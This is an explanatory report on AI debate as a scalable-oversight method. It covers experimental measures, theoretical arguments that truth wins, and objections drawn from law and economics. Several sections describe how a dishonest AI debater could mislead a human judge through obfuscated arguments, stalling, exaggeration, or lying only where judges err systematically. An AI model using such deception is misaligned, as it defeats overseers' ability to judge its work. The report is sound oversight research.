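# Does Truth Win Adversarial Debates? The Evidence from Human Argument

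## What it means for truth to win a debate, and how to test it

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising artificial intelligence. Two AI systems argue for different answers to the same question, and a judge, usually a person who could not settle the question alone, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at the AI company OpenAI, proposed the method. It can only work if the side with the true answer tends to win. Whether that happens depends on human judges as well as on the AI systems, and the long history of people arguing before judges, juries and audiences provides a good deal of evidence.

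Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of how people can judge the work of AI systems that know or can do more than they do. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that the overseer in such cases cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed. Much of today's training relies on people rating a system's outputs, and then makes highly rated outputs more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gives the example of a report whose science the reader does not understand. The reader can hardly say whether the report is correct, let alone how to improve it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) warns that raters in this position end up rewarding answers that sound true. A second system with the same knowledge, rewarded for finding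 fault, might find errors that the rater would miss.

### The procedure

In the form that most experimenters use, a debate runs like this:

1. The experimenter picks a question with two candidate answers, one correct and one incorrect, and assigns one to each debater.
2. The debaters state their cases and then reply to each other, up to a limit on turns or words.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which answer is right.
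4. The winner receives a reward and the loser an equal penalty, so neither gains by going easy on the other.

When the debaters are AI systems in training, the reward makes them more likely to reuse arguments that won. The reward depends on the verdict and not directly on the truth, so the hope is that debaters will learn to win by telling the truth.

In this report, the honest side is the debater with the correct answer and the dishonest side is the other, whatever either believes. Irving and colleagues' original proposal instead lets both systems choose their answers, including the same answer, so neither has to lie. For experiments, Irving and colleagues assigned one player to tell the truth and the other to lie, because people might be inclined to tell the truth, and an experiment in which nobody lies can't show how well lies do.

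They illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska, the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. If the first has no reply, Bali wins. The judge has heard nothing about beaches, prices or the weather in February, but assumes that a strong opponent would have raised any of these points had it been decisive. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, said in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that a win is evidence for an answer only if the losing debater played reasonably and brought up the relevant criticisms.

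### The claim about lying, and a test with people in every role

Irving and colleagues base their whole scheme on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They hope that, if this is true, debate has an equilibrium (a state in which neither debater can do better by changing strategy) where both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They support the claim with an argument from the theory of computation, but they call the claim empirical, so it may be true for some questions and judges and false for others.

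To refute a lie, the honest side has to find the flaw, explain it within the limits of the debate, and get the judge to accept the explanation. Critics have doubts about each step. The best-known failure at the first step is the obfuscated argument, a long argument containing an error that neither the opponent nor the judge can find. At the last step, the obstacle may be what the judge believed before the debate.

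In 2018 no AI system could hold a serious debate in ordinary language. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, therefore proposed using people as both the debaters and the judge, which would make the test a social science experiment that needed no machine learning. They worried most about whether the judge would be good enough. Their intuition was that debate would help a judge above some threshold of ability reach answers they could not reach alone, but would leave a weak or biased judge further from the truth than before. They did not know which side of that threshold most people fall on.

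Each experiment was meant to test whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. Debaters picked at random may lose when they lie simply because they are bad at lying. Irving and Askell therefore wanted debaters to practise against each other, with the frequent winners advancing. They accepted that even then, there might be a better way of lying that nobody had found.

AI systems can now debate in ordinary language, which removes one reason for using humans in their place. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used AI debaters and drew on 507 decisions by human judges. The other reason for using humans still applies, because developers train commercial models to be truthful, which can make them poor liars. When Michael and colleagues had GPT-4 argue for an answer, their human judges were right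 more often when it argued for the wrong one. A practised human liar may be a better guide to what a system would do if its training had rewarded it for winning by any means.

### The need for a known answer

Debate is meant for questions that nobody can otherwise answer, and on those questions nobody can check whether debate works. Irving and Askell's solution was to start with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not, so that the experimenter can score the judge's verdict.

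Researchers have created this gap in knowledge between debaters and judges in several ways. Michael and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. General knowledge was little help with invented stories, and in 91% of debates the judge began between 45% and 55% sure of either answer. Carro and colleagues chose scientific and technological developments that few people know about. Irving and Askell tried questions in theoretical computer science, with experts debating before a layperson.

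A known answer is not enough for a good test. Irving and Askell listed further conditions, of which these matter most for reading the evidence:

- The false answer must be plausible. If it is absurd, the honest side wins and nobody learns anything about debate.
- The debaters must know more than the judge, or the judge might as well answer directly.
- The full case for the true answer must not fit into one speech. Some questions have a demonstrable answer, one whose correctness a person who has not found it can recognise once somebody explains it. If the explanation is short, the honest side can simply give it, and the opponent hardly matters.
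- The judge must be able to check something. Two people who have seen a coin land cannot usefully debate the result before a third who has not. Everything they say is cheap talk, statements that cost nothing to make and that the listener cannot check. What helps is verifiable evidence, which a speaker can show or withhold but cannot fake, such as a certified quotation from the story.
- Lying must not give itself away through tone, hesitation or delay. A judge who gave each debater fifteen seconds to list details of a hidden photograph would soon catch a human liar, and would learn nothing about an AI system that invents details as quickly as it reports them.

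These conditions are hard to meet together. The more realistic and contested a question is, the harder it is to be sure of the answer, and experts who know enough to debate it may never have practised defending a false claim.

### Four measures

Even with a known answer, "truth won" can mean at least four things.

The judge's accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of oversight, as *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) shows with the example of a judge who always believes an AI system that chooses its own answer. The paper's model chose correctly more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so this judge would score above 90% without exercising any oversight.

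The gain over an unaided judge corrects for what the judge already knew. Researchers measure it either by having comparable judges answer without help or by asking the same judges before and after the debate. The correction can reverse a ranking. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), judges started at 63.2% and finished at 70.1%, while in Carro and colleagues they started at 41.3% and finished at 57.6%. The second group finished lower but gained more than twice as much. However, when debaters quote from a text that the unaided judge never sees, some of the gain may come from the quotations rather than the argument.

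Debate's gain over consultancy is meant to isolate the value of an opponent. In consultancy, the judge hears a single adviser, who is assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of training on human ratings, and doubled the adviser's word limit so that the judge had as much to read per round as in a debate. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also ran consultancy for both the correct and the incorrect answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call consultancy a likely weak baseline, since the adviser is wrong half the time and no one objects.

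In an invented example, judges answer 100 questions with two possible answers each. They get 60 right without help and 70 right after a debate. In consultancy, they get 45 of 50 right when the adviser defends the correct answer and 15 of 50 right when the adviser defends the false one, for a total of 60.

| Condition | Correct verdicts | Speaker for the true answer prevails | Speaker for the false answer prevails |
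|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judge | 60 of 100 | no speaker | no speaker |
| Consultancy | 60 of 100 | 45 of 50 (90%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Debate | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 (70%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

The adviser made no difference to the judges' total accuracy, but the judges followed the adviser on 80 of the 100 questions, and their accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the adviser told the truth. With an adviser who told the truth nine times in ten, the same judges would get 84 right, well above debate. With one who always lied, they would get 30. Debate does better only if the adviser is truthful less than two-thirds of the time. Debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy therefore depends on the experimenter's choice to decide by coin toss whether the adviser lies, so a study is much more useful if it reports the results for truthful and lying advisers separately instead of only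 the combined result.

The last two columns also show that adding an opponent lowers the truthful speaker's result by 20 points and the liar's by 40. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues base their preferred measure on this kind of comparison. They take the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to a system's answer when the system argues for the truth, and subtract the logarithm of that probability when it argues for the falsehood. If the judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A positive difference means that the system does better by telling the truth, and the calculation requires no assumption about how often the system lies.

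The fourth measure is the honest win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks the side defending the correct answer when the dishonest side is as able as it can be. In any one experiment with two assigned sides, this number equals the judge's accuracy, but the measure is distinct because it requires the dishonest side to be that skilled. Suppose the dishonest debaters in the invented example were beginners, and after a month of practice they win 55 debates instead of 30. The earlier figure of 70 was correct only for beginners, and a system in training gets far more practice than a person gets in a month.

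An average can also hide which questions judges get wrong. If 70 of 100 verdicts are correct, judges could be splitting 70 to 30 on every question. Honesty would then always be the better bet, and a majority vote of several independent judges would be more accurate than one judge. But truth could instead always win on 70 questions and always lose on the other 30. Extra judges don't fix this second pattern, called systematic judge error, because most judges make the same mistake. A system free to choose its answers could learn to recognise those 30 questions and lie only on them.

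Irving and colleagues came close to measuring the fourth quantity in a game without words. Two players saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels, six in all, to an image classifier that acted as judge. A search program chose the moves for both sides, running 10,000 simulated games before each one, and the liar won if any of the nine possible false digits could succeed. The honest player won 88.9% of the time, while the classifier recognised the digit from six random pixels in 59.4% of cases. Nobody can search spoken lies this thoroughly, so experiments with people can only measure the honest win rate against the liars who took part. That rate is an upper limit on the honest win rate against the best possible liar facing the same opponents and judges.

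### What trials and tournaments can add

Courts and debating competitions have produced far more adversarial argument than any laboratory. Irving and colleagues thought legal argument was a particularly useful analogy, since experts in court explain technical matters to jurors who know nothing about them. But neither setting comes with a known answer. After an acquittal, a researcher usually has no better way of knowing what happened than the jury had, and a tournament motion on whether to abolish prisons has no established correct answer.

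Researchers can still measure things that bear on the question. They can test whether stronger advocates win more often. But if hiring a better lawyer raises the chance of victory by ten points, that shows only that skill affects verdicts, since the better lawyer may as easily have been on the right side as the wrong one. Researchers can also test whether two people who hear the same case agree, but both could be wrong. Proof sometimes emerges later that a verdict was mistaken, but the cases where this happens are not a random sample of all verdicts.

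The rules also differ. Competitive debaters lose marks for leaving an opposing argument unanswered, so it can help to raise many points quickly, whereas in AI debate demonstrating one flaw is supposed to be enough. Michael and colleagues note that trial lawyers often face opponents with more money or evidence, while neither of two copies of the same AI system has that advantage. If the richer side wins too often in court, that is therefore weaker evidence against AI debate than it first appears. Similarly, a tournament won by the better speaker is little evidence of how much skill a debater needs to beat an opponent who is arguing for the truth.

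## The case that truth has the advantage

The three main arguments for expecting the true side to win come from the theory of computation, psychology and economics. They rest on different assumptions, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

### A lie has to hold up at every step

Irving and colleagues start from the fact that a complicated claim rests on smaller claims, which rest on smaller ones in turn. If the main claim is false, at least one of the claims beneath it must be false too. The honest debater challenges that claim, and the liar defends it with still smaller claims, at least one of which is again false. This continues until the two sides disagree about something the judge can check.

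Their example is counting prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. In a small version, two debaters disagree about how many primes lie between 0 and 15. The correct answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but the dishonest debater says seven.

1. The dishonest side has to divide its total between the two halves of the range. It says there are four primes from 0 to 7, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which is false. The honest side challenges the second figure.
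2. The dishonest side divides the three into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. The honest side again challenges the second figure.
3. The dishonest side divides the two into one prime from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. The honest side challenges the last figure.
4. The dishonest side now has to say that either 14 or 15 is prime, and chooses 15. The judge divides 15 by 3, and the dishonest side loses.

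The dishonest side could choose where to put its extra prime, but it had to put it somewhere in the range. The judge only had to check a few sums and one number. Since every step halves the range, a dispute about a million numbers would take about 20 steps. A debater who gives the correct answer, six, can't lose under this procedure, because every challenge ends at a true statement.

Irving and colleagues also describe a version played in ordinary language. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who can't see it. Each may reveal one pixel. Suppose the honest side says a certain point is the cat's green eye, and the dishonest side answers that it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. The honest side replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the small rectangle around that point. The dishonest side now needs a second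 lie to protect the first, and eventually the two disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which the honest side reveals. Irving and colleagues did not run a formal experiment, but when they played this informally, they found it extremely difficult to lie against someone who knew how to play.

The theory of computation lets us measure how much an opponent could add. Suppose the judge, H, can only carry out polynomial-time computations, meaning those whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q.

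- A judge working alone can answer the questions in the class P.
- A judge who checks a solution x proposed by an adviser can answer those in NP. The answer is yes if ∃x H(q, x), meaning that there is some x that the judge accepts.
- If an opponent may reply with y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that there is some x that the judge accepts whatever the opponent replies.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns may also grow polynomially, perfect play gives the right answer to every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and do not expect real systems to answer everything in PSPACE.

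The argument depends on the dishonest side being unable to change its story. In Irving and colleagues' game with handwritten digits, the honest player's win rate fell from 88.9% to 74.4% when the liar no longer had to name a false digit at the start.

Truth's advantage also depends on what the judge does after catching a lie. Michael and colleagues note that judges in the original proposal automatically vote against a debater caught lying, a rule they relaxed in their own experiments. If lies are easier to refute than truths, the best strategy under this rule is never to lie. Without the rule, a liar can lose one point and still win on the others. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge might see a debater's weaker point refuted and still believe the more emotionally convincing one. But the rule fits poorly when a conclusion rests on many weak clues, because an honest debater may include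 a clue that turns out to be wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each clue, so that an opponent can attack a weak clue only if the stated confidence is too high. They say this needs testing, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

The honest side must also be able to find the false step. In the example, it had to know the true number of primes in each half, which takes an enormous amount of work when the range is long enough. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the original framework assumed the honest side could simulate an exponential number of steps. They designed new procedures in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. This makes the theoretical case much stronger, because the honest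 side no longer has to match the liar's computing power.

Finally, a false argument has to contain a false step for the opponent to find. Irving and colleagues describe a process that involves chance, where a liar could choose the random events so that each one is plausible but the final result is almost impossible. In a reported run of forty heads, for instance, no single toss looks wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' procedures are also meant to cover systems that behave randomly.

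### People may judge arguments better than they make them

A result about an idealised judge does not show that people can judge debates well, but Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's argumentative theory of reasoning gives some grounds for thinking they can. According to this theory, the main function of reasoning is to exchange arguments with other people, rather than to improve one's own beliefs in private.

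*Natural born arguers*, a summary of the theory for researchers in education, illustrates it with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, usually reasoning that 10 cents and $1 make $1.10. But then the bat would cost only 90 cents more than the ball. The right answer is 5 cents, and only about 15% of people find it.

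Some psychologists attribute the mistake to limited working memory. According to the argumentative theory, people make it because they don't try to test their first answer. They look for reasons in its favour (a tendency called myside bias) and accept the first one that seems good enough. Intelligent and well-educated people do this too, and paying people for correct answers doesn't prevent it. Yet when somebody explains why the answer is 5 cents, many people understand immediately.

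These habits are bad for a person thinking alone, but they make sense in an argument. Mercier and Landemore (2012), in *Reasoning Is for Arguing*, compare testing reasoning on solitary thinkers to testing hands by asking people to walk on them. A speaker trying to convince someone needs reasons for only one side, and can start with an easy one because the listener will object if it is poor. The listener has to be open enough to learn something and strict enough not to be misled. People should therefore be more demanding about other people's arguments than about their own. If two people disagree, each finds reasons for one answer and has a motive to find faults the other overlooked.

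The theory predicts that groups whose members disagree will reason better than individuals, and that like-minded groups will become more convinced of what they already believed. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on group reasoning, many of which use puzzles with a demonstrable answer.

A debate before a judge differs from such a discussion. Mercier and Landemore count an exchange as deliberation only if each side's arguments have a real chance of influencing the other. Debaters with assigned sides don't meet this condition, because they use what they hear only as material for counterarguments. Only the judge is left to assess the arguments fairly. A judge with no opinion on the question may be better placed to do so than the members of a group, who have their own answers to defend. But a judge who already favours the false answer is likely to scrutinise the arguments for it as little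 as people scrutinise their own.

Strict assessment helps the truth only if the judge can see what is wrong with the false argument. Anybody can check an answer to the bat-and-ball problem, but the theory gives much less reason for confidence that the truth will win when the fault lies in a technical claim that the judge cannot assess even after hearing the objection.

### When both sides hold the same evidence

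The economic argument requires much less skill from the judge. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers people who have verifiable evidence and an interest in the decision. If two of them hold the same evidence and want opposite decisions, each will reveal whatever the other hides.

Take an invented dispute about a badly built roof. The client and the builder agree that repairs will cost $10,000. They both have copies of four further documents:

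- an invoice for a ruined ceiling, which adds $4,000 to the fair award
- a hotel bill, which adds $2,000
- a photograph showing that some of the damage is older than the roof, which takes off $3,000
- a receipt for repairs the builder has already paid for, which takes off $1,000

The fair award is therefore $12,000. The arbitrator is naive and assumes the parties have shown all the evidence. If only the client speaks, the arbitrator sees the invoice and the hotel bill and awards $16,000. If only the builder speaks, the arbitrator awards $6,000.

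If both of them speak, the client shows the invoice and the hotel bill, because leaving out the bill would lower the award by $2,000 and the builder wouldn't mention it. By the same reasoning, the builder shows the photograph and the receipt. The arbitrator sees all four documents and awards $12,000 without having suspected anybody of hiding anything.

The general argument does not require the documents to add up so neatly. Suppose the judge would decide d\* on all the evidence, but the evidence shown so far would lead to a different decision, d. Because the parties' interests are opposed, one of them prefers d\* to d. That party has all the evidence, so it can show the rest and get d\*. Therefore no other decision can be an equilibrium. When the question has only two answers, the party that prefers d\* is the honest side.

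Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, state the condition more generally, requiring that somebody want the facts known, whatever they are. A single advocate does not meet this condition. A sophisticated judge might still get the truth from one by assuming that any missing document is unfavourable, but the judge would need to know which documents ought to exist, which is unnecessary with two opposed parties.

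Changing the assumptions changes the award in the roof dispute:

| Situation | Naive arbitrator's award |
|---|---|
| Only the client speaks | $16,000 |
| Only the builder speaks | $6,000 |
| Both speak and both hold all four documents | $12,000 |
| Both speak, but the client has no copy of the ceiling invoice | $8,000 |
| Both speak, but the builder forges a receipt for a further $5,000 | $7,000 |

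Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, modelled a jury that has prior beliefs favouring one side and mistakes selected statistical evidence for a random sample. In their idealised model of civil litigation, the jury still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence. This addresses the worry that people believe what they want to hear, but only for jurors who change their minds when they see evidence.

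Each side must also be able to show the evidence that hurts its opponent. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two drug companies can each publish information only about their own drug. Half the customers buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. If both companies publish, each sells to 34% of customers, and if neither does, each sells to 25%. But a company that publishes alone sells to only 20% while its rival sells to 40%, so neither publishes, and customers get no information despite the competition. If each company could also publish information about the other's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

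They also assume that the listener can process everything without effort, so neither side can drown out the other with useless messages. In a real debate, the judge's attention is limited, and the number of words usually is too. An honest side that has all the evidence may still be unable to present it all.

Many situations fall between verifiable evidence and cheap talk because people can lie but risk something, such as their reputation, by doing so. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) models two equally informed opponents who face larger penalties for bigger lies. In some equilibria the listener always decides correctly, but Vaccari considers these implausible because they depend on odd beliefs about unexpected reports. In the more plausible equilibria, both sides tell the truth when the facts are very one-sided. Otherwise each sometimes lies, and the listener sometimes chooses wrongly.

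Adding an opponent can still help under these conditions. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) compares one biased source with two opposed ones, using the same criterion to choose among the many possible equilibria. The listener benefits from the second source if that source has enough to lose by lying. If it has little to lose, it still restrains the first source but adds distortions of its own. In AI debate, the rule that a debater caught lying loses would penalize lying, but only when the opponent can expose the lie.

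### Two advocates against one investigator

A court could also do without advocates and have a neutral official investigate the facts. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared the two methods and found that letting the parties argue is strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. That assumption favors the neutral official more than AI debate would, since the judge there usually knows far less than the debaters.

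Unlike Milgrom and Roberts, Shin allows for parties who may not have found the evidence. If neither side presents any, the arbitrator has to decide what to infer from their silence. The advantage comes from placing the burden of proof on the right party.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, side A is right in 50 of 100 disputes and side B is right in the other 50. A has a 90% chance of finding proof of the truth and B has a 30% chance. Each side shows proof that helps it and hides proof that doesn't.

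- When A is right, A shows proof in 45 of the 50 disputes.
- When B is right, B shows proof in 15 of the 50.
- In the other 40, nobody shows anything. A is right in 5 of these and B in 35.

A's silence suggests that A is in the wrong, since A would probably have found any proof in its favour. An arbitrator who rules against A whenever both parties are silent therefore decides 95 of the 100 disputes correctly (45 that A proves, 15 that B proves, and 35 in which both are silent and B is right). An investigator with a 60% chance of finding proof, the average of the two parties' chances, settles 60 disputes and guesses right in half of the remaining 40, for a total of 80.

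If the arbitrator puts the burden on B instead, the total falls to 65, so the arbitrator needs a good idea of which party is more likely to have the evidence. If both parties have a 60% chance, the two methods tie at 80 in this simplified version, although the adversarial method is strictly better in Shin's fuller model. In an earlier version of the paper, Shin (1996) traced the advantage to increasing returns. Improving a party's information is worth more the better informed that party already is, whereas this is not true of an investigator's information.

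Shin warned that the result might not hold if parties could misrepresent the evidence. Vaccari later confirmed this by showing that, when lying has any finite cost, an investigator with good enough information can do better than a judge listening to two opponents.

### What each argument assumes

All of these arguments require the judge to be able to recognise something as correct or genuine. They differ in how much else they require of the judge and in whether the two sides must be equally matched.

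| Argument | Access to evidence | Faking | Ability of the two sides | What the judge must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flaw is enough (Irving and colleagues) | The honest side can find the false step, and can bring the dispute down to something checkable | Debaters may lie in words, but cannot fake whatever settles the last step | Roughly equal, or a procedure that makes up for the difference | Follow the disputed steps, recognise a refutation and vote against a debater caught lying |
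| Argumentative theory (Mercier and Sperber) | Each side can find the good reasons for its answer | The judge can detect false claims, at least once the opponent objects | Both can explain their case | Be willing to change their mind, and notice a bad argument |
| Disclosure (Milgrom and Roberts) | Both sides hold all the evidence and can show it | Impossible | Equal access matters, and eloquence does not | Decide correctly on the full evidence, with no need to suspect anyone |
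| Two advocates against an investigator (Shin) | Either side may lack evidence | Impossible | May be unequal | Know who is more likely to have proof, and draw the right conclusion from silence |

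## The case that persuasion and truth come apart

Sceptics of AI debate expect practice to make debaters more persuasive, but doubt that it will help the honest side more than the dishonest one. On a complicated question, such as whether a piece of software is safe to run, a very capable system might be able to convince a person of either answer about equally easily, in which case the verdict would depend on something other than the truth.

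### Short falsehoods and long refutations

A false claim can be short and attractive but take a long explanation to refute. For example, someone might say that a town has twice the national rate of a rare cancer, so the local factory must be to blame. An opponent has to explain that in a country with thousands of towns, chance alone will give some of them double the average rate, and that towns with older residents have more cancer anyway. A judge who has never studied statistics may need a lesson to follow the explanation.

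A long reply also gives the opponent more to attack. If a judge has an independent 95% chance of accepting each step of a sound 20-step argument, the judge will accept the whole argument only 36% of the time. The opponent only has to dispute the step that the judge finds hardest to believe.

Irving and colleagues expect the weakness of long arguments to hurt the liar instead, because an attack on a true step fails once the dispute reaches something the judge can check. This depends on how judges treat a true step under attack. If they always get the final check right, extra steps only make the debate longer, but if they sometimes reject true steps, each extra step gives the liar another chance to find one they will reject.

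Rebuttal solves part of this problem. The honest side can claim that chance alone would produce towns like this one, and explain the statistics only where the opponent objects. A supervisor could also reject any proposal whose defence is too long to follow and ask for a simpler one, although this would mean losing some good proposals. Neither measure helps if the judge cannot understand the one step in dispute.

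### A model in which length decides

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) study the problem with a model they call feature debate. The world is a list of features, and the question is about some of them. Two debaters who know every feature take turns, each revealing one feature per round. They never lie, because Kovařík and Carey assume that the opponent would point out a lie and the judge would check and punish it. The judge starts with the correct probabilities and updates them correctly, but hears only N rounds. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate does better.

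If the answer depends on N features or fewer, the debate tracks the truth. For example, a two-round debate might be about whether both valves in a machine work, when each has a 50% chance of working. If both do, the honest side can reveal one valve in each round, and the opponent can't stop the judge from becoming certain.

Suppose the machine has five valves, all working, and the debate still lasts two rounds. The honest side shows two working valves, while the dishonest side uses its turns to state irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the casing. The judge gives each of the three unseen valves a 1/2 chance of working, and so puts the probability that all five work at one in eight. The judge therefore prefers the false answer, although neither side has lied.

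The example also shows two limits of the length argument. First, the side with the shorter proof has the advantage, and that is sometimes the honest side. If one valve had been broken, the honest side could have won in a single turn by showing it. Second, the judge in the model draws no conclusion from what the debaters leave out. A judge who noticed that the dishonest side had two chances to show a broken valve and used neither would probably have got the answer right.

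Kovařík and Carey's own remedy is to allow broader claims. If the honest side may say "all five valves work", the opponent has to name one that doesn't, and the judge can settle the matter by checking that valve. They consider such claims critical to the success of debate. However, they also describe failures that are harder to repair:

- The dishonest side can stall by revealing an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely fix. The honest side then has to spend a turn, or several, revealing the fix. With enough of these problems, the judge runs out of patience. (Obfuscated arguments are worse, because there the honest side can't find the answer at all.)
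- Some questions stay open until the last fact is known. If the question is whether the number of working valves is odd, any unseen valve can reverse the answer. A judge who expects unseen valves to be broken will feel confident after every turn, yet change sides whenever somebody reveals a working one.

In debates of the second kind, whoever speaks last has an advantage, which experimenters can test for by running the debate again with the order reversed. If the judge ends at 30% when one side speaks last and at 70% when the other does, at least one of these estimates must be 20 points or more from the truth. If the two estimates match, that proves much less, since the liar in the five-valve debate wins no matter who speaks last.

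Debate does better when each argument is an independent clue. The strengths of the clues then add up (on a logarithmic scale), and the order of speaking makes no difference. But when the case for the truth consists of many weak clues, a short debate can still favour the wrong answer, even if the judge weighs every clue correctly. For example, if the true answer has ten clues of strength 1 and the false answer has two of strength 3, the full evidence favours the truth by 10 to 6. If the judge starts out neutral and each side presents one clue per round, the false answer leads by 6 to 2 after two rounds. The honest side draws level in the sixth round and leads in the seventh.

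### Competition and the judge's mistakes

The judge in feature debate makes no errors of reasoning, but real judges do. Some sceptics compare debate to a market to show why competition might not correct these errors. In an ideal competitive market, the price of a product falls to what it costs to make, but buyers may still overvalue it. Suppose a sweet costs 20 cents to make and gives 10 cents' worth of pleasure, but buyers always expect three times that, or 30 cents' worth. Competition will bring the price down to 20 cents, and people will keep buying the sweets even though they lose 10 cents on each one.

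Debaters compete to say whatever the judge finds convincing. If a certain fallacy sways the judge, a debater who uses it will beat one who doesn't, and training will reward using it. Skilled debaters on both sides would therefore find the most persuasive arguments, which are the most accurate ones only if accuracy is what persuades the judge.

The analogy is imperfect because a rival sweet maker gains little from telling people that they overrate sweets, while the honest side in a debate gains from every mistake it corrects in its own favour. Competition should therefore remove mistakes that disappear when somebody points them out, such as a wrong date or a missing fact. The objection still holds for mistakes that persist after a good explanation. For example, a judge with a strong prior belief may understand a correction and still not accept it.

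A supervisor who can tolerate some errors does not need judges who never prefer a false argument to the correct reply, though sceptics sometimes conclude that debate is safe only with such judges. Systematic judge error would still be a problem. Kovařík and Carey note that the worst-case failures they constructed might become normal with a biased judge.

### Extreme readings of shared evidence

Even random mistakes can change what the two sides argue. Opponents who reveal all their evidence, as in Milgrom and Roberts's model, can still disagree about what it means. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, model a trial where everyone has seen the evidence and each side offers a statistical account of it. The court tries to choose the account that fits better.

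If the court compares the two accounts perfectly, both sides offer the most accurate one, because any exaggeration would lose to a slightly more accurate rival. But a side can gain by exaggerating if the court sometimes errs, since a more extreme claim wins less often and brings in more when it wins.

In their worked example, scaled here so that damages range from zero to $1 million, two pieces of evidence point to $200,000 and $500,000. The best-fitting account puts damages at $349,000. The plaintiff claims $507,000 and the defendant offers $253,000. The court chooses the plaintiff's figure 43% of the time, so the average award is $362,000. This is higher than the best-fitting figure, even though the plaintiff's account is more extreme and fits the evidence less well than the defendant's.

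This happens because the evidence lies in the lower half of the range, which leaves more room to exaggerate upwards. The plaintiff also proposes a wider spread around the average, in effect arguing that two pieces of evidence don't show much. Froeb and colleagues call this an obfuscation strategy.

The bias in the example is only $13,000, but each verdict is either $158,000 too high or $96,000 too low. For a supervisor who holds one debate on an important question, this unpredictability matters more than the bias. Both problems shrink as the court gets better at comparing the accounts or as evidence accumulates. Rebuttal should help with the comparison, so the strength of this objection depends on how much error remains after rebuttal. The objection applies most directly to Irving and colleagues' original proposal, where debaters choose their own answers. Debaters with assigned answers can't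 make those answers more extreme, but they can still exaggerate what the evidence shows.

### When talk costs nothing

Cheap talk is a problem even for a judge who makes no mistakes. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) consider an adviser who knows a number and a listener who must act on it. The listener knows that the adviser would like a somewhat different action from the one that is best for the listener. Crawford and Sobel show that the adviser will in effect report only a range that contains the number. The listener does better when the adviser's interests are closer to the listener's own.

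An example in *Lecture 4* of the game theorist Alexander Wolitzky's notes (Wolitzky 2024) shows how much information a small conflict of interest can destroy. In a version with an invented setting, a surveyor knows the right budget for a repair, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and wants the client to set the budget 10 too high. If the client believed exact figures, the surveyor would add 10, so the client can't rely on them. The most the surveyor can credibly report is whether the right budget is below or above 30. The client then chooses the middle of the range, 15 or 65. When the right budget is exactly 30, the surveyor wants 40, which is equally far from both choices. Below 30 the surveyor prefers 15, and above 30 prefers 65, so the surveyor has no reason to lie. By the same arithmetic, once the surveyor's bias reaches 25, the surveyor can't credibly tell the client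 anything about the right budget.

*An experimental study of strategic information transmission* tested this theory with people in a laboratory and also found that messages became less informative as the two sides' preferences diverged.

A debater with an assigned answer has a much larger conflict of interest than the surveyor. The surveyor wants the budget to rise when the repair costs more, but the debater wants the same verdict whatever the facts. Wolitzky gives this as a case where cheap talk from a single adviser conveys no information.

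Adding an opposing adviser can help the decision-maker when the advisers' biases are moderate. *A model of expertise* (2001) shows that consulting two experts with opposite biases is always better than consulting one, and that an extended debate with rebuttal may bring out the whole truth. But the experts in such models still care somewhat about the facts. Another way to get the truth from two advisers is to threaten that, if their reports disagree, the decision will be one they both hate. AI debate can't use this threat, because the two sides have to disagree and any outcome that is worse for one is better for the other.

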